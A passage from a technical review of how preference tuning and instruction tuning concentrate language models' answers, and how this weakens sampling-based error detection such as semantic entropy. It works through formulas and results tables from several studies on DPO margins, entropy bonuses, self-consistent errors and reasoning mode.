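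Adding the penalty prevents this but brings in the reference model's biases. In the Australia example, a model that matched the raters' preferences exactly would answer Sydney 54% of the time and each of the others 23%. With the penalty at β = 1, the probabilities become 70%, 18% and 12% because the reference model already favoured Sydney. Xiao and colleagues stress that the bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so collecting more or better ratings wouldn't remove it.

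Small values of β concentrate probability much more. Slocum and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, the optimum weights each answer by the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 to 100 at typical settings. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model rates equally, the tuned model gives it 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. Even a 55–45 split multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 7 at β = 0.1 and by about 500 million at β = 0.01. On obscure factual questions, raters who can't tell which date is right will still lean slightly one way by chance, and the formula amplifies that lean.

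Both papers are mainly about opinions, where minority views have value in themselves. On factual questions, losing the alternative answers matters because they were the sign that the model was unsure.

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. Zephyr still gave about eight groups per ten answers in Liu's tests. According to Xiao and colleagues, stopping early appears to be one of OpenAI's approaches to the problem, but it only limits how far the model moves toward a biased target. The formula is best read as showing which way preference tuning pushes a model and where the model would end up if training reached the optimum.

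### Whether DPO has a limit

DPO has no separate reward model, so the difference between the tuned model and the reference model takes the reward's place. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the margin is

Δ = ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − ln(π(b)/π_ref(b))

Δ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of a against b. The loss for the pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability.

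Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that this loss pushes the margin up without limit. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. They conclude that on facts the model doesn't know, DPO drives the probability of an answer's first token toward 1 and the entropy of that token's distribution toward 0.

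The derivative is correct for a single pair seen in one direction, but raters often disagree. Suppose a share q of them prefers a and the rest prefer b. The average loss is then

−q ln σ(βΔ) − (1 − q) ln σ(−βΔ)

Its derivative is β(σ(βΔ) − q), which is 0 when βΔ = ln(q/(1 − q)), so the optimum is finite whenever q is between 0 and 1. For q = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the optimal Δ is 8.5, and the odds grow 4,784-fold, the same as in RLHF. A finite optimum therefore does not protect a consistency check when β is small. If q = 1, the optimum is infinite, as Huang and colleagues claim.

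Real preference data has features of both cases. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, according to Slocum and colleagues. If every pair were equally contested, raters would split about 75–25 on each one. But the dataset only labels one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, with no record of opposing votes. A model can therefore learn about the disagreement only from similar pairs with conflicting labels. If it generalizes across them, it behaves as though q were below 1. If it memorizes each pair, it behaves as though q were 1. Repeated passes over the same data make memorization more likely.

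Even then, the margin grows slowly. The gradient that increases it is strongest at the start and falls to about 1% of that strength by βΔ = 5, so each further increase takes many more training steps than the last.

An unlimited margin also doesn't imply zero entropy. The margin compares only two answers, and training can raise it by making the rejected answer rarer. If Canberra's probability fell toward 0 while Sydney kept 60% and Melbourne 40%, the margin between Sydney and Canberra would grow without limit, but the semantic entropy would stay at 0.67. The proof also assumes that the reference model's probabilities are close to uniform over the whole vocabulary for an unknown fact. On the researchers' own questions, the first-token entropy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model averaged 3.6 nats, out of a maximum of 11.8.

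### What instruction tuning adds

SFT minimizes −ln π(y*), where y* is the example answer. It pushes up each token of the example in proportion to 1 − π, the probability the model still gives to other tokens, so the effect fades as the model learns the example. Training levels off when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Huang and colleagues estimate that, because wording in human text varies, the probability of the example token stays at about 0.60 to 0.85, which leaves some probability for other tokens.

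The extra factor in DPO's push, βσ(−βΔ), is well below 1 at ordinary settings, so on its own it weakens the push on the preferred answer, although it has been described as an accelerator. More importantly, DPO also pushes the rejected answer down, and when the same answer in a pair is always preferred, DPO has no target frequency at which the push would stop.

Huang and colleagues tested checkpoints from each training stage of Zephyr and Tulu-3 on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Models often, but not always, repeat these errors in every sample.

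| Model line | Stage | First-token entropy (nats) | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base (Mistral-7B) | 3.15 | 186 |
| Zephyr | SFT | 1.98 | 13 |
| Zephyr | DPO | 0.70 | 655 |
| Tulu-3 | Base (Llama-3.1-8B) | 3.63 | 63 |
| Tulu-3 | SFT | 2.82 | 258 |
| Tulu-3 | DPO | 2.15 | 621 |
| Tulu-3 | Checkable rewards | 1.94 | 852 |

SFT accounts for just under half of the total drop in first-token entropy in both model lines. The Tulu-3 figures are more trustworthy because Tulu-3's answers stayed about three tokens long, so the first token usually began the answer itself. Zephyr's wrong answers grew from 3 tokens to 13 after SFT and 41 after DPO, so much of its drop in entropy may come from learning to open with a word such as "The". The longer sentences also explain why Zephyr made only 13 confident errors after SFT, since ordinary variation in wording pulls the average probability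 below 0.95.

The last Tulu-3 stage shows that the problem isn't limited to human preferences. Its checkable reward gives every wrong answer 0, so it doesn't discourage the model from settling on one wrong answer. However, Liu's count of answer groups hardly changed between the Tulu-3 base model and the finished version. Either the grouping by letter overlap missed the change, or much of the lost entropy didn't affect which answers the model gave.

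Preference tuning multiplies the odds that SFT has already set. If SFT raises the probability of the answer "Sydney" from 50% to 80%, its odds quadruple before preference tuning begins. Springer and colleagues found that a model's stories become less varied as it fits its SFT data better, and that adding SFT examples reduces the variety further. They attribute this to the examples being less varied in content than the pre-training text.

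### Why raters' taste for assured answers matters

The formula concentrates probability on the answers raters prefer, and raters who know the correct answer will usually prefer it. The risk is in questions they can't or don't check, where they may choose an answer for its style. Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors partly to raters rewarding assertive answers. They cite work on sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues (2024) for this and didn't measure assertiveness in their own training pairs.

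How much this preference harms a consistency check depends on whether it is for a particular answer or for a tone. In the worked example, raters favoured Sydney itself. Suppose instead that they prefer assured wording to hedged wording 70% of the time, whatever the answer, and that the reference model sounds assured in 80% of its Sydney answers, a third of its Canberra answers and half of its Melbourne answers. At β = 0.1, the hedged answers almost disappear, and the assured ones keep their relative shares, which are 67% Sydney, 17% Canberra and 17% Melbourne. Semantic entropy falls only from 1.03 to 0.87.

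If raters rewarded only a confident tone, a reader of a single answer would lose the warning that a hedge gives, but repeated samples would still disagree. Real raters probably respond to both tone and content, and a reward model trained on their choices may not separate the two.

### Limiting the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues propose a bounded version of DPO that replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a cap M. Once a pair reaches its cap, its gradient is 0 and it stops affecting the model. The cap is

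M = M_0 exp(−γ H/ln|V|)

where H is the entropy of the reference model's first token, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and M_0 and γ are settings. The cap is therefore lower when the reference model is unsure. The paper's main text gives M_0 = 3.8 and γ = 1, but several experiments in its appendix use 3.0 and 2.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes over the data, known as epochs. They then counted confident errors on the 22,267 questions:

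| Epochs | Standard DPO | Bounded DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1,745 | 1,605 | 8.0% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% comes from the eighth epoch. After one epoch, the reduction across four starting models (SFT and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) ranged from 2.4% to 10.8%. An appendix table gives different reductions for epochs two (5.3%), three (21.9%) and five (25.1%).

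Most of the large reduction comes from standard DPO getting worse. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors, and bounded DPO stayed close to that number until the eighth epoch. After ten epochs, it had reduced the number by only about 8%. Standard DPO also lost accuracy, falling from 47.6% after one epoch to 42.9% after ten, while bounded DPO stayed at 47.6%. Ten passes over 3,000 pairs can lead a model to memorize them, and the Olmo 3 developers used at least 200,000 pairs, so the later epochs are weak evidence about ordinary preference tuning. The one-epoch effect is hard to trust because it is so small. Other tables in the paper list 1,366 and 1,630 confident errors for the same starting model, a spread several times larger than the 39 errors that bounded DPO removed in one epoch.

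Making the cap depend on entropy seems to have little effect. On a pilot set of 2,000 questions, there were 153 confident errors with standard DPO, 142 with a fixed cap and 138 with the default entropy-dependent cap.

A more basic limitation is that the cap of 3.8 on βΔ corresponds to 98% agreement among raters. In the Australia example, raters split 70–30 and the margin settles at βΔ = 0.85, far below the cap, so bounded DPO would still push Sydney to 0.9998 at β = 0.1. The method keeps the margin from growing without limit on pairs labeled in only one direction, but it doesn't prevent the concentration caused by a small β.

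Huang and colleagues did measure how well agreement across five samples detects errors among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC was 0.535 for the starting model, 0.508 after standard DPO and 0.658 after bounded DPO. This is the most direct evidence that a change to preference tuning can help a consistency check, but each model was tested on its own confident answers, so the three sets of questions differ. The appendix doesn't make clear how many epochs the tested models were trained for. It is also odd that bounded DPO beats the starting model so clearly, because a cap on further change should at best preserve what the starting model had.

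The researchers checked for side effects with benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, on which bounded DPO matched or slightly beat the starting model. Those benchmarks don't measure whether raters like its answers as much, and preference tuning is meant to produce answers that raters like.

### Adding an entropy bonus

The KL penalty combines two things. It equals the cross-entropy between the tuned and reference models, which penalizes answers that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy of the tuned model, which rewards variety. A single β sets the weight of both. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy its own weight α, in both a reinforcement learning version and a DPO-style version. The best possible model becomes

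π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α = β is equivalent to RLHF. Raising α above β has the same effect as applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers instead of single tokens. This keeps the answers in the same order of probability, which ordinary per-token temperature doesn't guarantee.

In the Australia example with β = 0.1, setting α = 0.2 lowers the probability of Sydney from 99.98% to 98%, and all ten samples still agree 82% of the time. Setting α = 1 gives 56% Sydney, 23% Canberra and 22% Melbourne, so all ten samples almost never agree.

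However, the bonus also flattens the distribution over answers on questions that the model usually gets right. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 98% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 1% of the time, and raters can't tell the three apart. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the right answer falls to 44% and the semantic entropy rises to 1.07, higher than the 0.99 on the Australia question. A check that flags high entropy would then be more likely to flag this question than the Australia one. More variety helps detection only if it appears mainly on questions that the model gets wrong.

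The DPO-style version has the same problem with pairs seen in only one direction. Its loss has the same σ form, so widening the gap between the two answers in such a pair always lowers the loss.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps with standard DPO and with the new method. At α/β = 2, the new method's stories about a doctor varied more in names, genders and family relationships than standard DPO's. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 also increased variety but produced many non-words. The other experiments tested solving hard math problems in several attempts and calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the new method was less overconfident. Calibration is the closest of these to error detection, but it is a different property. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence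 can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues go further and drop the reference model from the penalty, leaving only an entropy bonus with weight 1. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the raters' preferences. In practice, they restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language, because the unrestricted version has numerical problems. Compared with standard RLHF, the method reduced the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

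That divergence measures agreement with raters, which is a poor guide to whether the tuned model's answers reflect its own uncertainty. If 99% of raters preferred Sydney, a model that matched them would nearly always say Sydney, however unsure it had been before tuning. If raters split evenly on a fact that the model knows, it would learn to vary its answers. For a consistency check, preserving the reference model's uncertainty is more useful than copying the raters' disagreements, and a larger β preserves it more directly than an entropy bonus does.

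### Rewarding novelty and preserving pre-training variety

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward bonus for unusual text. A small network learns to predict the model's next internal state, and the model gets the bonus when the prediction is poor and the chosen token wasn't the most likely one. As the network improves, familiar text gets a smaller bonus, which encourages the model to produce different text.

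The evaluation compared ten completions per prompt at temperature 1, for several models on summarization and instruction following. For Gemma-2B on summaries, the share of distinct word sequences was 0.40 after SFT, 0.21 after standard RLHF and 0.28 after RLHF with a novelty bonus. The average similarity in meaning between completions was 0.54, 0.70 and 0.67 respectively. The bonus therefore recovered 37% of the lost variety in wording but only 18% of the lost variety in meaning, which is the kind a consistency check relies on. The reward model's scores stayed about the same as with standard RLHF. The evaluation covered only quality and diversity, so the bonus's effect on error detection is unknown. The bonus also takes no account of whether an answer is right.

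Springer and colleagues address the loss of diversity at the SFT stage instead. They put short annotations in front of pre-training documents, listing details such as topic, domain and named entities. The SFT examples have annotations too, but the model isn't trained to predict them during SFT, so the spread of annotations it learned in pre-training should survive. When the model answers a prompt, it first writes an annotation and then a response that fits it. In their tests, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between standard SFT and the base model.

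Their benchmarks measure diversity and quality, not error detection. The approach could plausibly help with factual questions, since an annotation that lists entities might name Sydney in one sample and Canberra in another, according to the base model's uncertainty. It requires changes to pre-training, so an existing base model would need further pre-training to use it.

### Rewarding disagreement among wrong answers

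Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train models directly for the pattern that consistency checks assume, in which right answers agree and wrong answers differ from one another. Their method applies to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, because it requires knowing which answers are right.

For each question, the model generates eight answers. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a bonus weighted by λ, which rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The bonus is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong.

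Suppose five of the eight answers are Sydney, two are Canberra and one is Melbourne, with λ = 0.8. Each Canberra answer agrees with one of the other seven and earns 1 + 0.8 × 1/7 = 1.11. Each Sydney answer disagrees with three of the other seven and earns 0.8 × 3/7 = 0.34. The Melbourne answer disagrees with all seven and earns 0.8. The average is 0.59, and GRPO raises the probability of answers above the average, so Canberra and Melbourne become more likely and Sydney less likely. A reward for correctness alone would give Sydney and Melbourne the same score.

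Three instruction-tuned models were trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Semantic entropy over 16 samples was then used to detect errors on HotpotQA and three other question sets. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | With the agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
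| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The gains held on the three datasets that the models hadn't trained on and under four other ways of scoring agreement. Average accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the accuracy from training on correctness alone, although on HotpotQA itself Llama reached 27% instead of 31%. Without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3% after 2,000 questions, because the model could earn the agreement bonus by giving many different wrong answers.

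Yu and colleagues' labelling rule probably inflates these AUROCs. They counted a question as correct if at least half of its 16 samples were right. If the samples scatter so widely that no answer reaches half, the question is automatically labelled wrong, which ties high entropy to the "wrong" label. The rule applies to all three columns but particularly favours a method that trains wrong answers to scatter. Labelling one separately generated answer per question, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would be a stricter test.

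The method also can't make a wrong answer less frequent unless the model sometimes gives a different one. If all eight answers are Sydney, none disagrees with the others, so each gets a reward of 0. Every reward then equals the group average, and GRPO makes no change.

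## Wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample

Preference tuning is one possible reason a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. How much worse a consistency check performs also depends on how many of the model's errors repeat in this way.

### The self-consistent error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a repeated wrong answer a self-consistent error. They identify one as follows:

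1. Generate an answer at temperature 0, called the greedy answer, and confirm that it is wrong.
2. Generate 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5.
3. Compare the meanings of the 16 answers in pairs, with the grouping method that Kuhn and colleagues used. If they all mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent.

Unlike Liu's single-cluster rate, this count leaves out questions that the model gets right.

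Temperature affects which errors count as self-consistent. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model answers Sydney 80% of the time and Canberra otherwise, and that a single token decides between them. The chance that 15 samples are all Sydney is 0.8^15, or 3.5%. At temperature 0.5, Sydney's share rises to 94% and the chance of 15 matching samples to 40%. Some of these self-consistent errors would therefore show disagreement at temperature 1, the setting that Farquhar and colleagues used. Grouping mistakes can have the opposite effect, because a self-consistent error counts as inconsistent if the grouping model wrongly separates two answers, as it did with "1998" and "1 October 1998".

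### Misconceptions and errors that survive rephrasing

The definition does not specify why the model repeats a wrong answer. One possible cause is a misconception in the training data. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked models who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but her case is much less famous. Based on web searches, the researchers guess that the model picked up the popular version of the story.

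Farquhar and colleagues mention two other causes of consistent errors: false statements that earned the model a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They exclude all of these from "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If the model is right under any of these conditions, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it is always wrong and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation.

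The table shows how the three papers would classify a model that wrongly answers Sydney at temperature 0 and never expresses doubt.

| Repeated answers to the original question | Answers to rephrased questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | Never Canberra | Not a confabulation | Self-consistent | Confabulation |
| Always Sydney | Sometimes Canberra | Not a confabulation | Self-consistent | Semantic illusion |
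| Sydney or Melbourne | Never Canberra | Confabulation | Inconsistent | Confabulation |
| Sydney or Canberra | Sometimes Canberra | Confabulation | Inconsistent | Semantic illusion |

A consistency check that resamples the original question can catch only the errors in the last two rows. It misses the error in the second row even though the model can produce the right answer.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. With about ten rephrasings per question, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations in their sense. In the remaining 2%, the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once. The 36% is an upper bound, because testing more conditions can only reveal more right answers. Adding an instruction that allowed the model to say it didn't know reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty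 to 32%. A model that is wrong under every rephrasing can therefore still express uncertainty when the prompt allows it.

We can't tell from these shares how often errors are self-consistent, because Kim and colleagues' category of confabulations includes cases where the model gives a different wrong answer each time.

### Semantic entropy on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and question set. One contained self-consistent errors, the other contained an equal number of inconsistent errors, and both included the same number of right answers. They then measured how well semantic entropy, computed from ten samples at temperature 0.5, distinguished the errors from the right answers.

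| Model | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The AUROC on self-consistent errors is close to or below 0.5 for every model, largely because of how the test selects these errors. Tan and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent only if all its samples agreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples. If every self-consistent error had an entropy of exactly 0, each would tie with the right answers that also had an entropy of 0 and score below the rest. The AUROC would then be half the share of right answers on which all samples agreed, so it could not exceed 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ,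 an AUROC of 0.46 would correspond to full agreement on 92% of the right answers.

Two of the eight figures are slightly above 0.5, so some of the self-consistent errors must have had an entropy above 0. That could happen if the ten scoring samples were not among the 15 used for sorting, or if the grouping differed slightly between the two steps.

The same selection inflates the results for inconsistent errors. An error counts as inconsistent only if at least one answer disagreed, and semantic entropy is designed to detect that disagreement. So neither column shows how well the check would work on all of a model's errors.

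We can estimate this from the share of errors that are self-consistent. The overall figure is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by the share of each kind of error:

AUROC = s × AUROC_self-consistent + (1 − s) × AUROC_inconsistent

Here s is the share of errors that are self-consistent, and the calculation assumes that the right answers are the same in both tests. With Llama-3.1-8B's SciQ figures, the overall AUROC is 0.84 if s is 10%, 0.76 if s is 30% and 0.67 if s is 50%. The overall AUROC therefore depends heavily on s, but Tan and colleagues' test sets don't reflect s because they contain equal numbers of self-consistent and other errors.

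Detectors based on other signals also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they lost less than semantic entropy did.

### Self-consistent errors and model size

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models ranging in size from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-72B. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This finding, unlike the AUROC gap, doesn't follow from how they defined the groups.

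It also means that s, the self-consistent share of errors, rises with model size. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but s rises from 25% to 50%. If semantic entropy had the same AUROC on each kind of error as it does for Llama-3.1-8B, its overall AUROC would be 0.78 on the small model and 0.67 on the larger one.

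All nine models were instruction-tuned, and the study didn't include their base versions, so it can't show whether tuning caused the self-consistent errors. Larger models could repeat their errors because they learn common misconceptions more firmly, or because tuning narrows their output more. Springer and colleagues' finding that larger chat models wrote less varied stories fits the second explanation, but it isn't about factual errors. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes, and call for controlled experiments.

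### How common these errors are

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three chat models on FinQA. Each question comes with an excerpt from a company's financial filing, and the model has to find the relevant figures and calculate a number. Wang generated a greedy answer and eight more at temperature 0.7, and called the answer confident if all eight matched the greedy answer to within 2%, allowing for differences in units such as percentages and decimals.

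| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, all samples agree (share of all questions) | Wrong, samples differ (share of all questions) | Share of wrong answers on which all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 19% | 11% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 14% | 18% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 5% | 35% | 13% |

The 19%, 14% and 5% are shares of all questions. The last column, calculated from Wang's counts, is closer to s. By that measure, a check based on these samples would find no disagreement on most of Qwen3-8B's errors but only about one in eight of Llama's. Among answers with full agreement, 15% to 23% were wrong, depending on the model. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions with simpler tasks, 4% to 7% of all answers were wrong despite full agreement.

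All three models are chat models of similar size, so knowing only that a model has been tuned does not help much in predicting how often it repeats its errors. Details of the tuning or the pre-training data could still explain the differences between the models.

The sampling settings probably raised all three figures. At each step, Wang kept only the tokens in the top 80% of the probability, at most 20 of them, while Farquhar and colleagues kept the top 90% and up to 50. The grading also adds uncertainty, because Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are wrong, about as large as Llama's 5%. Between 4% and 11% of the confident wrong answers were refusals, such as a statement that the filing didn't contain the figure.

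Most of these errors came from mistakes in finding or using figures, not from misconceptions about the world. In 38% to 53% of the confident errors, the model found the right figures but used the wrong operation or made an arithmetic slip. In another 27% to 38%, it missed at least one of the figures it needed, for example by reading the wrong year. A model can therefore repeat an error because it approaches a problem the same wrong way every time.

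Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied repeated runs of GPT-4.1 that members of a graduate course submitted separately. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, 28% of cases were wrong with high agreement in every person's runs, and 50% were wrong with high agreement in at least one person's runs. The count therefore depends considerably on the prompt and the particular run. Ding also found that some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

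The position of the options also produced some of the agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and one model chose option D too rarely regardless of its content. A model that favours certain positions will give consistent answers across samples even when it has no preference for the content of those options.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* reduces this problem by changing the order of the options instead of resampling.

 

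Each of the twelve models in that 2026 paper gave the same wrong answer under all eight orderings on between 12.1% and 27.0% of 1,700 questions. The paper's figures for two ordinary language models imply lower rates, about 8% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 6% for GLM-5.3-Flash, so either the twelve exclude these two or one of the figures is wrong. A habit of picking one position can't produce the same answer under every ordering, so these errors reflect a preference for the wrong content.

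### Whether different models share the same errors

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that common misconceptions are not the main cause, since they should lead models trained on similar text to repeat the same errors. The low overlap is partly due to size, though, because a model five times larger will know some answers that the smaller one doesn't.

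*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on GPQA and found that all four were marked wrong on only 6 of 198 questions. On two of those six, the models were right but the grader failed to recognise their answer format. On another, they gave a chemical quantity per mole when the expected answer was per gram. On each of 530 math problems, at least one model was right.

Shared misconceptions therefore seem to explain only a minority of repeated errors, at least on these question sets. Most of the errors appear to depend on something particular to each model, such as its training data or tuning. This is consistent with the formula for preference tuning, in which a slight lean toward a wrong answer can grow into near certainty, but other explanations fit equally well.

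### The same error in a base model and a chat model

Ganesh and colleagues compare the base model Llama-3-8B with its chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a question from Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. The question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is being tested for Lyme disease. Both models gave the same wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base model's choice changed, but the chat model chose tetracycline every time. Unlike amoxicillin, tetracycline has known risks for pregnant women.

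One would expect this pattern if tuning made errors more consistent, but it comes from a single question that the researchers chose as an illustration. The variation also came from changing the order of the options, not from resampling.

Their wider results show no general effect of tuning on consistency. They measured the share of Med-HALT questions on which a model's choice changed at least once across 20 orderings. The share was 50% to 56% for four base models from other families, 31% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 61% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, so one chat model was much more consistent than the base models and the other was less consistent.

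The type of question also seems to matter. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, while errors on Med-HALT were much more random. This is plausible because TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions, and it suggests that Liu's rates on TruthfulQA may be higher than on ordinary questions. But the researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT and only the example questions before the real one on TruthfulQA. The second change is milder and would probably make any model look more consistent.

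### Reasoning mode and the collision index

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether a model's wrong answers become more alike when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Qwen3 suits this test because a setting in its chat template turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually also differ in training data, tuning and size, so comparing them wouldn't settle the question.

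Althoubi measured concentration with the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. For one question,

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of times the wrong answer a appears. Suppose eight samples contain two Canberras, four Sydneys and two Melbournes. The Canberras are right and don't count, so n = 6 and C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. If all six wrong answers were Sydney, C would be 1, and if all six were different, it would be 0. Skobelev and colleagues' collision probability covers all answers, whereas this index covers only the wrong ones.

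The main experiment used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on five sets of questions, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain math problems with open-ended answers. GPQA-Diamond has four answer options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten. The last two columns show the share of questions on which at most three of the eight samples were right.

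| Questions | Qwen3 size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
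| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on, by a median of 0.133. The comparisons come from only two models and use each set of questions twice, so this evidence is weaker than the probability of 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, that would apply if they were independent and reasoning made no difference. Only six of the ten differences were statistically distinguishable from zero individually, so Althoubi relies on the consistent direction across both models.

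Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the questions they still got wrong were probably harder, and wrong answers to hard questions might be more alike anyway. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. This is the best evidence in the paper that reasoning itself concentrates errors. Reasoning also cut the number of different answers to the math problems by 35% to 57%, but this is weaker evidence because a more accurate model will give fewer different answers in any case.

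Four other models give weaker support. Althoubi compared four reasoning models (the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and two Olmo-3-Think models) with four non-reasoning ones (the two Qwen3 models with reasoning off and two Gemma-3 models). On MATH-500, every reasoning model had a higher index than every non-reasoning one. On each of the two multiple-choice sets, this held for 14 of the 16 pairs. Of the 16 predictions Althoubi wrote down before running the relevant analyses, five didn't fully hold. Two of those were that the smaller Olmo model would have a higher index than a Gemma model on the multiple-choice sets, and one missed by only 0.001.

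Since the weights are the same in both modes, errors can become more concentrated without any further preference tuning. Tuning may still play a part, because Qwen3's developers trained the model to work in both modes, and that training may have taught it to settle on an answer more firmly when it reasons first. Testing this would require running the same comparison on copies of a model saved before and after each training stage.

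### Effects on voting and on error detection

Many developers sample a model several times and take the most common answer, which is called majority voting. More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, because wrong votes are split among fewer answers. But Althoubi found little overall harm. Voting mostly matters on questions where fewer than half the samples are right, and reasoning cut the average share of these questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. However, this group includes questions on which every sample is wrong, where voting can't help. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, these make up about half of the group or more. Each non-reasoning model had 121 to 154 questions on which some but fewer than half of the samples were right, and each reasoning model had 47 to 107.

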